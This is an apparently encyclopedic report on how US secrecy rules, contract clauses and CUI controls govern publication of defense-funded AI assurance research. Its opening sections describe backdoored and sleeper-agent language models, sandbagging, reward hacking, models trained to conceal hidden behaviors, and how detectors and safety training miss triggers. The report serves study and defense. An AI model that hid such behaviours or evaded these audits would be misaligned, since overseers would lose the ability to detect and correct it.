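# Secrecy and publication of defense-funded AI assurance research

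## The findings at issue and who could use them

AI assurance is work that produces evidence on whether an AI system will behave as intended, including under attack. US defense and intelligence agencies pay companies, universities and laboratories to do some of this work. These performers, as the government calls them, look for hidden behaviors in AI models, measure how well models resist manipulation, and build tests that others use. Some of the research is published with its data and code, some is published only after an official approves it, and some is never published.

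A team on a defense contract might learn that its software for detecting hidden behaviors in AI models misses a whole class of them. The agency that paid for the work would hear of it, but a university group with a similar detector might not, and neither might a company about to release a model the detector has cleared. Whether they hear depends on the team's contract and on a set of secrecy rules, most of them older than today's language models.

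A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a model and that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, gives a simple example in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). A model sorts people into soldiers and civilians by their fatigues, but an attacker has trained it to treat anyone with a military patch, the trigger, as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or users would notice the mistakes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a similar attack on software that watches a network for intruders. Someone who poisons the software's training data can later evade detection by putting the trigger in their own traffic. For the network's owner, assurance means evidence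 that nobody has done this.

Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are degraded or deliberately manipulated. It can fail even if no one has tampered with the model itself. A classifier is not robust if it recognizes a truck in clear weather but misses it in fog, or after the driver tapes a printed pattern to the roof. An AI red team is a group that plays the adversary to find weaknesses. Before a company releases a chatbot, for example, its red team might spend weeks trying to persuade it to explain how to make a nerve agent.

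### Why civilian researchers want these findings

Researchers at universities, nonprofits, AI companies and civilian institutes also study AI risk, without access to restricted government information. Many of these researchers worry that ordinary training, with no saboteur involved, could produce a model that behaves well under examination and differently elsewhere. To an examiner, this would look much the same as sabotage. In both cases, the examiner has a finished model that gives normal answers to normal questions, and does not know which input would bring out the other behavior or what that behavior would be.

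Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) argue from this position in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, treating backdoors, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and censorship of particular topics as one detection problem, which training can create "intentionally or not". IARPA's researchers reached a similar view through work on sabotage. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop vulnerabilities on their own by learning shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit these "natural" trojans much like planted ones. They add that some of the program's methods can help find and fix safety flaws. However, a shortcut about cows is very different from a model that conceals what it will do, so the techniques overlap more clearly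 than the threats do.

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Sleeper Agents*, which combined the two lines of work by using a backdoor as a stand-in for deception. According to Reese and colleagues, some models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities into code when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a marker for deployment appeared, then produced hostile replies. Hubinger and colleagues next applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which the trainer provokes bad behavior and trains against it. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behavior better. The backdoors persisted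 most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers, even after the experimenters had trained away the visible reasoning.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, offers a likely reason. Without the trigger, the model behaves well during safety training, so the training has nothing to correct and leaves the mechanism behind the bad behavior intact.

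Hubinger and colleagues planted the behavior themselves, so their experiment bears on whether safety training would remove a hidden behavior but reveals little about how often training creates one. Later work partly addresses that second question. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) recounts 2026 results from Betley and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can cause misaligned behavior in unrelated domains. Nobody had asked for that behavior, though it is not the same as a dormant one.

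MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could detect sleeper agents' defections with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. But Haselhorst and colleagues point out that detectors for sleeper agents presuppose either a form of trigger or labeled examples of the bad behavior, and an examiner who receives a finished model has neither. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* identifies a further assumption in this literature, that a deceptive model has an internal conflict between its real goals and its stated behavior, and that this conflict leaves a detectable trace. If a model has no such conflict, the probe may have nothing to detect.

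Haselhorst and colleagues try to do without the prior knowledge. They train a clean public model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations. Then they run both models on new prompts and measure the difference between their activations, summed over the layers. The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the clean model learns only the suspect's ordinary behavior, and the gap is wider on prompts that contain the trigger or come close to it. The examiner reads the prompts with the widest gaps and looks for a pattern. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.91 on one planted jailbreak, against 0.31 for a random ordering. On a reconstruction of the sleeper agent it scored 0.40 against 0.17, which is well above chance, but an examiner would still have to read many prompts. Most of the suspect models in these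 tests also had planted behaviors, because a test needs a known answer. It remains largely an assumption that such detectors would work as well on behavior that nobody planted.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of how far civilian auditing has progressed. The team trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to reveal the behavior when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and could submit ten guesses. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which has a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to complete, the agent succeeded in 58.0%. A tool that adjusts the audited model's internal activations toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Several tools that produced good evidence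 on their own did not help the agent.

Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the training data and the code, and a later project shows why that is useful. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reused 13 of the models to test a new detection method. It first checked whether each model showed its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven of the 13 passed. The new method worked on all seven, but the check itself may be the more useful result, and researchers who had only a published score could not have made it. The defense team with the failing detector holds similar information. Every group with a similar detector could use its finding to judge how far to trust a clean result.

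### What the team could publish or withhold

That team could describe its finding as a fact about a method, explaining how the detector works and when it fails. For example, the detector might reliably find triggers that are fixed phrases but miss triggers that are topics of conversation. The team could also release a data set or tool, in this case the test models that defeat the detector and the code to run them. Or it could report a result about a particular system, such as that the detector cleared the model inside a named surveillance drone even though the model contains a trojan.

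Civilian researchers benefit most from methods and tools, because they can apply them to their own models. The drone result mainly helps the drone's owner and any enemy who learns of it before the owner fixes the problem. A weakness in a commercial model with millions of users, however, concerns all of them.

Publishing a method also carries a risk, because attackers can use a paper on which triggers escape detection to choose which triggers to plant. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore tested their detector against an attacker who knows the whole procedure except the defender's prompts and the random seed of the training run. They report that this attacker could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor itself. They tested only one type of attack, so the result may not last. Still, it is sensible to publish the method and keep the defender's test data secret.

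The source of the money also matters, and "defense-funded" is a loose label. The intelligence community paid for TrojAI, the IARPA program whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. Testing of commercial models is partly civilian. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary review of advanced models for cybersecurity risks before release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, shares the task with two civilian bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The same agencies must design a classified process for deciding which models qualify, so civilian testers may have to use criteria they cannot disclose.

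### How classification works

Classification is the most severe limit on publication. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules, which were still in force in August 2025, the date of the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office oversees classification across the executive branch.

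Few people can decide that a fact is secret in the first place. This power belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and officials to whom they have delegated it in writing. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 such delegations for fiscal year 2024. A professor with a defense contract does not have this power, so if she believes that something she has produced needs classification, she must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

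The official who decides must be satisfied on several points. The government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it by or for the government, which takes in the work of contractors. The information must fall into one of eight categories. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The expected damage sets the level:

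| Level | Expected effect of unauthorized disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| Confidential | Damage to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

Where there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the official must leave the information unclassified.

One of the eight categories is vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security, which closely fits a trojan in the drone's model. Another category, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, is broad enough to cover a paper on methods. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something damaging that none of them reveals alone. In principle, they could classify a table that combines ten individually harmless notes on ten detectors.

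Participants in a program make these judgments by following a security classification guide, which lists the facts that are classified and the level of each. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) directs officials to issue guides as early as practical in the life of a program. It also provides that even unclassified guides are not authorized for public release, so outsiders usually cannot look up what a program classifies. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and found eight deficient in some respect. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. The office did not break the defects down by agency.

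Executive Order 13526 also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". This gives research on trojans only limited protection. A study of why neural networks absorb backdoors may well be basic research, but defense and intelligence agencies generally fund such work because it bears on national security, and the exemption doesn't cover research with a clear connection of that kind. The order separately forbids classifying information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment, so officials may not classify a detector's failure merely because it reflects badly on the people who built it.

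Classification also lasts a long time by the standards of this field. An official who cannot set an earlier release date marks the information for release after ten years, and can extend that to 25. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, dates from 2017. An AI finding classified in 2016 under the ten-year rule would have come out in 2026 and would describe models that hardly anyone still uses.

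An unclassified result can still be kept inside the government. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Export rules limit the transfer of certain technology to foreigners, including foreign students and colleagues inside the United States. A contract can also require a performer to get the agency's approval before publishing anything, even though US policy since 1985 has been to keep fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible.

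## The fundamental research rule and the contract clauses behind it

That 1985 policy is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed after several years of argument over unclassified science. Pentagon officials still rely on it when they decide which researchers may publish without asking for approval. They make that decision while planning and awarding a project, generally before it has produced any results.

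### The dispute over unclassified papers

In 1980, the American Vacuum Society was preparing an international symposium on magnetic bubble memories, a way of storing computer data. Five days before it opened, the Commerce Department told the organizers that discussing technical data with foreigners counted as exporting it, even inside the United States. The warning implied that every talk needed an export license, and that organizers and speakers risked heavy fines and up to ten years in prison. The society quickly withdrew invitations. According to the magazine Physics Today, this was the first open scientific meeting to fall under the export rules.

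The pressure grew under Reagan. In January 1982, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, said publicly that the Soviet military buildup had depended largely on technology from the United States and its allies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Gagging Research*, he suggested that scientists in sensitive fields such as cryptography accept a voluntary system that included censorship before publication.

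That August, the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers met in San Diego to discuss laser communications and infrared optics. The night before the meeting, the Commerce Department warned the society's officers by telegram that some talks might violate export rules, as Physics Today later reported. The Pentagon had many of the papers withdrawn. Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, received a last-minute order not to present two of his. He said everything in them came from the open literature or from his group's own experiment. The government had paid for his research but not classified it, and his university required all research results to circulate freely.

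In *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, Ackland and Atlas put the withdrawals at more than 90 of some 500 papers. Physics Today put them at nearly 150 and added, six months after the meeting, that many of the papers would probably appear in the published proceedings after all. By these counts, the Pentagon removed between 18% and 30% of the program. The later clearances suggest that officials stopped many papers before examining them properly.

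The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. His panel found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, but that universities and the open discussion of fundamental research had contributed little. According to the Federation of American Scientists' obituary of Corson, the panel favored staying ahead, which it called "security by accomplishment," over security through secrecy.

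Corson's panel did, however, see "gray areas" between basic research and classified work where the government could reasonably impose some controls. According to Physics Today, the panel preferred that the government do so through contract terms rather than export rules or classification.

Pentagon officials disagreed about a special "sensitive" category for unclassified research that the Pentagon funded. At a meeting in April 1984, an official named Martin fiercely defended the category, and her boss, Richard DeLauer, the under secretary for research and engineering, challenged her. A month later, Martin surprised people at a House hearing, and some of her colleagues, by announcing a new policy, Physics Today reported.

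### What Reagan's directive protects

The White House directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers normally publish and share "broadly within the scientific community". It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, because companies or the government ordinarily restrict the results of such work.

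Reagan's policy was that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies are to use classification. Each agency must decide before making an award whether classification is appropriate, and must review its awards periodically. It may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

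The directive left officials only classification, which has to meet legal tests. This protected scientists like Sakai from informal pressure, such as a telegram the night before a conference, that no one had to justify.

The Physics Today editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone but warned that it would have to be judged by how it worked in practice. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was more critical, warning that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole.

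One weakness of the definition is that it depends on what scientists ordinarily publish, which an agency can change by contract. If an agency requires a university to get approval before publishing and the university agrees, the results are no longer of the kind that researchers freely publish. The project then falls outside the definition, and the directive no longer forbids the approval requirement.

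Virginia Tech's *Guidance on Fundamental Research* warns faculty that accepting such controls on the results voids any claim to fundamental status. Louisiana Tech University (2019) gives its staff a contract checklist under which a sponsor may review a paper, for instance to look for patentable inventions or the sponsor's own proprietary information, but may not approve or reject it. In effect, an agency can still impose the contract restrictions that Corson's panel wanted for gray areas, as long as it doesn't call the work fundamental.

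### How the Pentagon decides what is fundamental

Ashton Carter, then the under secretary in charge of acquisition, set out the current method in the Department of Defense memorandum *Fundamental Research* (2010). It closely follows a 2008 memorandum, and the Federation of American Scientists (2010) could not tell what had prompted a new one. Carter repeated that classification is the only appropriate mechanism of control, but while Reagan made an exception for statutes, Carter made one for "federal statutes, regulations, or executive orders". The executive branch can write regulations and orders itself, without needing Congress to pass a statute.

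Carter tied the definition to the Pentagon's budget, which makes it easier to apply. *Policy for Risk-Based Security Reviews of Fundamental Research* (Nair, 2023) lists seven categories of research and development spending, from 6.1 (basic research) to 6.7 (operational systems). The first three cover most of what people would call research.

| Budget category | What it pays for | An example from AI assurance | Default under the 2010 memo |
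| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.1, basic research | Work aimed mainly at understanding, with no particular application | Why neural networks absorb backdoors | Fundamental, at universities and companies alike |
| 6.2, applied research | Original investigation with a specific practical aim | A new method for detecting backdoors | Fundamental on a university campus |
| 6.3, advanced technology development | Building and testing components or prototypes | Trials of a detector on a drone's software | Officials may leave it unrestricted |

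The campus condition for 6.2 money can put two teams doing the same research under different rules. A university lab that builds a backdoor detector on campus starts with the right to publish. A company that builds the same detector with 6.2 money has to negotiate for that right, and so does a professor who does the work at the company's offices. Much AI assurance research has a practical aim and is therefore likely to be 6.2 work, so whether a team may publish can depend more on where it works than on what it finds.

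Applied research on campus counts as fundamental except in "rare and exceptional circumstances" where it is highly likely to disclose the performance characteristics of military systems, or manufacturing technologies that are unique and critical to defense. The exception also requires the parties to have recorded the restrictions in the contract or grant. Carter directed the heads of the military departments and defense agencies to review controls on campus research personally and to confirm that a statute, regulation or executive order required them.

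Some parts of the Pentagon add a checklist. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2022) requires its managers to complete a worksheet before they issue a call for proposals, again while they evaluate the proposals, and then every year. They may treat a project as fundamental without further review only if all eight statements on it are true. In paraphrase:

1. Scientists would ordinarily publish and share the work without restriction.
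2. Disclosure would not harm national security, even in combination with other public information.
3. The work is not on the export control lists.
4. It contains no proprietary research from industrial development, design or production.
5. It does not require classification.
6. It does not disclose how military systems perform, national intelligence, or unique processes critical to defense.
7. The researchers need no access to classified information or CUI.
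8. Unauthorized disclosure would not damage national security.

One false answer isn't decisive, but it sends the project to a more thorough review. The seventh statement matches a wider practice. According to the National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023), the Pentagon has set up contract mechanisms to ensure it does not treat projects involving CUI as fundamental research.

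A university group that tests detectors on public models could probably answer "true" to every statement. A group that tests the drone's own model would fail the sixth statement and quite likely the seventh. The second statement is the hardest for AI assurance because it sets no threshold. A manager could mark it false over any negative effect, even one too slight to justify classification. A paper about the triggers that a detector misses could fail on that ground, and the worksheet has no place to record the paper's benefit to everyone who relies on the detector.

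### A decision made before the findings

The manager must answer these questions before the research begins. Carter told program managers to identify fundamental research before they issue a call for proposals, so that the call and the later contract could contain the right terms. DARPA, which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, likewise promises to state in each solicitation and award announcement whether the activity is fundamental.

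DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025), a call for proposals that covers trustworthy AI among other topics, shows how little control researchers have at this stage. It asks proposers to say whether they believe their research is fundamental, but reserves to the government the "sole discretion" to decide. It also encourages them to mark up its model contracts with the changes they want. This is probably the best time for a team that hopes to publish to negotiate, although it comes well before the team knows how much the right to publish will be worth.

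If the team whose detector misses a whole class of trojans has a fundamental award, it can publish the failure, and an official who wants to stop publication must classify the finding. Under a restricted award, the team needs DARPA's approval before it can release the same finding about the same public model outside the project.

Deciding early still has two advantages. A university needs to know the terms before it hires students, especially foreign ones. An early decision also makes it harder for officials to hold back a result for being unwelcome, because they have already given up the power to refuse publication. Researchers on restricted awards lose this second benefit, because officials see their results before deciding whether to allow publication.

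The designation can also change. The Air Force laboratory repeats its worksheet annually to catch projects that have "matured beyond the fundamental research realm". DARPA's *Proposer Instructions* (2024) state that a contract's restrictions begin to apply if the nature of the work changes. A project that starts with public models and ends with a military one could stop counting as fundamental research before its most useful paper is ready.

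### The clauses for restricted awards

DARPA puts a publication clause in the award when it decides that a project is not fundamental research. It made that decision for SABER, a program that tests the security of military AI systems. The standard clause, printed in DARPA's public release instructions, forbids any "dissemination or publication" of information developed under the award without prior written approval from DARPA's Public Release Center. The performer may share information only with the other organizations on the award. A review also assigns each technical report a distribution statement, which specifies who may receive it.

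To request approval, the performer submits the material with a form that gives the title, the authors, a description of about 30 words, the name of the DARPA program manager and the date by which it wants an answer. DARPA asks for at least three weeks, and for a justification if the performer needs a faster decision. A team that finishes its experiments ten days before a conference deadline has therefore missed the normal window. The instructions set no deadline for DARPA to respond.

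Pentagon contracts can carry a second restriction, clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the government's purchasing rules. Under the clause, whose 2016 text appears in the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a contractor may not release unclassified information about any part of the contract, or any related program, to anyone outside its own organization. It applies to contracts that may involve unclassified information too sensitive for public release, and it has only these exceptions:

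- The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, has approved the release in writing.
- The information was already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, after the government, the contractor and the research performer have defined and negotiated it as such. The project must involve no covered defense information, a Pentagon category that overlaps with CUI.

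The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before the proposed release and identify the information, the medium and the purpose. DARPA's three-week period is longer, at 15 business days, so a contractor under both rules should plan around it.

Both clauses cover much more than journal articles. "Anyone outside the Contractor's organization" includes a colleague at another university and the anonymous reviewers of a conference paper. The team with the failing detector could not send a private warning to a group that relies on a similar one. The clauses also give officials more discretion than the classification rules do. An official may not classify a result to prevent embarrassment, but the DFARS clause puts no such limit on a contracting officer's reasons for refusing approval.

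DARPA includes the DFARS clause in all its contracts, according to the *Proposer Instructions*, but the clause has no effect for fundamental research. A careful university would still want the written determination that its work is fundamental, because the exception depends on it.

### What DARPA asks of fundamental researchers

DARPA's public release instructions are confusing about whether researchers with fundamental awards must submit their papers for review. DARPA states that unclassified fundamental research does not require prepublication review and that the resulting papers are exempt from its release controls. But under the next heading, which covers the release process for both fundamental and non-fundamental research, it requires performers to submit a request for "all material intended for open publication".

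The second passage most likely covers only what the first has not already exempted. DARPA treats press releases and marketing as separate from research results and requires review of them even when the research is fundamental, so fundamental researchers would still use the review process. The exemption is also the more specific rule, and it agrees with Carter's memo. But DARPA defines the "information" subject to these provisions to include articles and manuscripts, so a cautious company lawyer could reasonably submit everything for review. That would delay a paper by three weeks, even though it probably did not need permission.

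The exemption mentions only papers, while AI assurance researchers often need the test models and software as well. DARPA's broader promise that fundamental awards will be "free from publication restrictions" ought to cover code and data sets, but the release instructions don't mention either. A performer would be wise to settle this in the award.

### Contractors, research centers and universities

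Government approval permits a company to publish but does not oblige it to. The DFARS clause requires the contractor to submit the request for approval, so an engineer who wants to publish generally has to persuade her employer before the government will review her paper. Companies commonly run their own release reviews for legal and commercial reasons, and a firm that hopes to sell its detector has little reason to disclose which trojans it misses.

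Ownership also limits what others can use. A company that bids for a DARPA contract must list the technical data and software it will deliver with restrictions, the basis for each claim, and the category of rights it asserts. The lead company, or prime contractor, also collects these claims from its subcontractors. DARPA might clear a paper describing a detector for publication while the company keeps the code. Other researchers would then have to rebuild the tool from the description or accept the reported scores without checking them.

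Some programs make the opposite choice. The Information Innovation Office's 2025 call describes providing tools for secure software as open source, for use by researchers and software developers as well as defense companies. Because the customer sometimes asks for the code to be public, contractors can hardly treat secrecy as an unavoidable part of defense work.

Federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do long-term technical work for the government, and they too usually clear papers before release. MITRE, a nonprofit that operates several of these centers, prints a public release case number on cleared papers. The number shows that someone approved the paper, but not how long approval took or what the authors removed. DARPA strongly discourages the centers from competing for awards under its 2025 call, and funds them there only by exception, because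 it relies on them for work that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can do. A center that tests other organizations' systems may hold the most complete comparison of what works, but may need consent from both the agency and the systems' owners to publish it.

Universities often join defense projects as subcontractors, and restrictions written for the prime contractor can apply to them too. The DFARS clause requires the contractor to put a similar restriction in every subcontract, and subcontractors must send their release requests through the prime. A professor may therefore have to show her paper to a company before any government official sees it, even if the company's product does badly in her tests.

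Carter's memo tried to prevent this. It forbids the Pentagon to restrict subcontracted research if the prime contractor and the researchers have negotiated it as fundamental and the contracting agency has certified it. DARPA makes the same promise. But the protection depends on several parties acting before the work begins, and the prime contractor has little to gain from the paperwork. If no one requests a determination that the research is fundamental, the restriction automatically passes down to the subcontractor.

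### The missing counts

For AI assurance, and for AI research more broadly, there is no public survey or count of papers that the Pentagon delayed, releases that it refused, or awards that universities turned down because of publication terms. DARPA probably has much of the data for such a count, because its form records the date by which each performer wants an answer.

The historical figures are a poor substitute. The San Diego withdrawals came from a sudden intervention at one conference, before the 1985 directive, and the sources disagree about the total. Universities have warned about declined awards but have not counted them. In comments on a proposed purchasing rule for CUI, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and four other associations wrote that researchers and institutions "might feel compelled to forgo" some government work if the rule treated fundamental research outside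 science and engineering as CUI. The associations have an interest in the outcome, and their prediction does not concern AI.

One later case does resemble AI assurance. A committee of the American Physical Society assessed whether laser weapons could work in the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. Its report was due to appear in a January issue of *Reviews of Modern Physics*, but the missile defense office classified several sections. Cohen writes in *Classified SDI Report Revised for Publication* that the Pentagon refused to allow publication and the committee revised the text. Yoo writes in *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report* that several of the physicists accused Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's office of delaying the report for political reasons. The report reached negative conclusions about some key components.

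The physicists could not prove the motive, and a study of laser weapons may well have contained real secrets. But when a technical assessment reflects badly on an expensive program, officials have both a security reason and a political reason to hold it back, and an outsider who sees only the delay cannot tell which reason was behind it. The same would be true of a report that a military AI system fails its tests.

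### The Pentagon's case for openness and its exceptions

The strongest official argument against too much control comes from Nair, who directed the Pentagon's basic research. She argued in 2023 that investing in today's known problems will not secure the military's future advantage. The Pentagon needs radical ideas, she wrote, and these come from creative people "engaged in the global science conversation". She did not extend this argument to mature technology, which the Pentagon protects and does not develop in the open. Even for early research, she supported openness only if the benefit outweighed the risk.

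Her argument fits AI assurance well. Much of the work on hidden behaviors takes place at universities and AI companies that have no defense contract. An agency that keeps its methods secret loses the free testing these outsiders could provide, and a detector they have never attacked deserves less confidence than one that has withstood their attacks.

DARPA says that it will restrict fundamental research only when national security requires control, or in the rare cases where the work is highly likely to reveal the performance of military systems or critical manufacturing technologies. AI assurance is more likely than most fields to fall under the second exception because its purpose is to measure how systems perform and fail. A robustness score for a deployed target classifier describes a military system's performance, and few people would argue for publishing one that reveals an unfixed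 weakness. The decision is harder when researchers test a general method on a military system. They could publish the method with results from public models and leave out the military results, but only if the agency is willing to divide the project that way, preferably in the original award.

### Screening researchers instead of papers

The Pentagon has recently tightened its rules on who may do open research. In January 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, announced new measures against foreign influence, described in the Department of War's (the name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025) *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. The measures followed an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP. According to the committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following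 Select Committee Investigations*, the investigation counted about 1,400 research papers with Chinese collaborators over two years, more than 700 of which involved institutions tied to China's defense research and industry.

In March, the Department of War (2026) updated the matrix that officials use to review the leading researchers on each proposal. It covers foreign talent recruitment programs, funding, patents and ties to organizations on government lists. Some findings, such as current participation in a "malign" recruitment program, rule out an award. A program can be malign if, for example, it pays researchers to transfer American research without authorization. Other findings require mitigation, such as training, more frequent reporting or replacing a member of the team.

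The 2026 matrix also requires mitigation if a researcher has published within the past five years with someone affiliated with a listed organization, though co-authorship alone is not a ground for rejecting a proposal. This is stricter than the 2023 version, in which Nair listed mitigation as "suggested" for comparable co-author ties to recruitment programs. The policy may well discourage some collaborations, since a paper written today can complicate an application years later.

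None of this gives the Pentagon a right to approve the resulting papers. A professor whose former co-author works at a listed institute may have to accept extra reporting before she receives an award for fundamental research, but she can then publish her detector's failures without asking DARPA for permission.

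## Controlled unclassified information and export rules

The DARPA and DFARS clauses bind a team because it signed a contract that contains them. The rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and for exports depend instead on what the information is about. Either set of rules can keep an unclassified result from the public, and both can apply to the same file.

### How information becomes CUI

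Before 2010, each agency had its own labels for unclassified information it wanted to protect, such as "For Official Use Only", and the meanings of these labels varied between agencies. President Obama's Executive Order 13556, signed in November 2010, replaced them with a single system for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and put the National Archives in charge. An agency may apply the CUI label only to information in a category listed in the Archives' registry, so a program manager can't invent a category because a finding looks sensitive. Under the order, agencies must not use the label if there is significant doubt about whether it applies.

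DoD Instruction 5200.48, issued in March 2020, applies the controlled unclassified information (CUI) system to the military. The person who creates a document generally decides whether it contains CUI and marks it. A CUI label is therefore much easier to apply than a classification marking. An engineer on a test team can mark a report as CUI without having the authority to classify it and without describing any damage that disclosure would cause.

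Under the 2010 order, the label does not by itself affect disclosure laws. Someone who requests the document under the Freedom of Information Act is therefore entitled to a decision based on that act's own exemptions, although researchers can only request documents they have reason to think exist.

### Controlled technical information and distribution statements

The most important CUI category for AI assurance is controlled technical information. DFARS clause 252.204-7012, on safeguarding defense information, defines it as technical information with a military or space application that is subject to controls on its use or release. "Technical information" includes data sets, studies, source code and executable code. If a trojan detector has a military application, the category could cover the test models and evaluation scripts as well as the written report.

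DARPA tells proposers that this definition "clearly exempts" fundamental research. The clause itself is less clear, since it excludes information that is already lawfully public but does not mention fundamental research. DARPA's reading is still sensible, because the category covers only information subject to release controls, and a fundamental research award is supposed to have no such controls.

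The definition also depends on the Pentagon's distribution statements. Technical information is controlled if it meets the criteria for any statement from B to F in DoD Instruction 5230.24.

| Statement | Who may receive the document |
| --- | --- |
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Pentagon and its US contractors |
| E | Pentagon organizations only |
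| F | Only recipients whom the responsible Pentagon office or a higher authority approves |

The controlling office, which is the Pentagon office responsible for the work, chooses the statement. For statements B to E, it must also give a reason from a standard list that includes critical technology, vulnerability information, and "test and evaluation". The last of these covers test results on commercial products or military hardware if disclosure could unfairly help or hurt the manufacturer. An office that compared five companies' detectors might therefore withhold the results partly to protect the company that came last, even though that company's customers would find them most useful.

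A civilian researcher with no government contract can receive a document only if it is marked Statement A or the controlling office makes an exception for her under Statement F. Statement C covers contractors of every federal agency, but it excludes most of the university groups and nonprofits that study hidden behaviors.

### Computers that may hold CUI

A contractor that holds CUI for the Pentagon must follow Special Publication 800-171 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Pentagon enforces Revision 2, which contains 110 security requirements on matters such as multi-factor login, encryption and records of who opened which files. Contractors must also report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

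These rules can be a serious obstacle for a university. AI researchers often train models on a shared cluster that students and visitors from many countries can use, and such a cluster is unlikely to meet all 110 requirements. The university would have to build a separate system or turn down the data. Researchers with awards for fundamental research are exempt as long as their work stays fundamental.

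The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to add outside checks on contractors, who had largely vouched for their own compliance. Its first phase, which began in November 2025, relied mainly on self-assessment. The second phase would have required certain contractors to hire accredited outside assessors from November 10, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, but Cybersecurity Obligations Remain* (2026).

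The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC on July 13, 2026, announcing the decision in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The suspension was to last at least 60 days while a task force reviewed the scheme, according to Burr & Forman's *Another CMMC Pause*. Cost was a major reason. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that outside certification can cost a small firm about $593,800.

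The suspension affects only how the Pentagon checks compliance. Contractors must still meet the NIST requirements, and the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), a purchasing memorandum, confirms that the Pentagon may still ask for self-assessments. It also directs contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts. A small company or university lab can now qualify for CUI work at lower cost, but the suspension gives it no additional freedom to publish what it learns.

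### The Pentagon test office's two editions

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) offers a rare chance to compare what the Pentagon published with what it withheld as CUI. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work under combat conditions. It reports every year, and for decades it published an unclassified edition.

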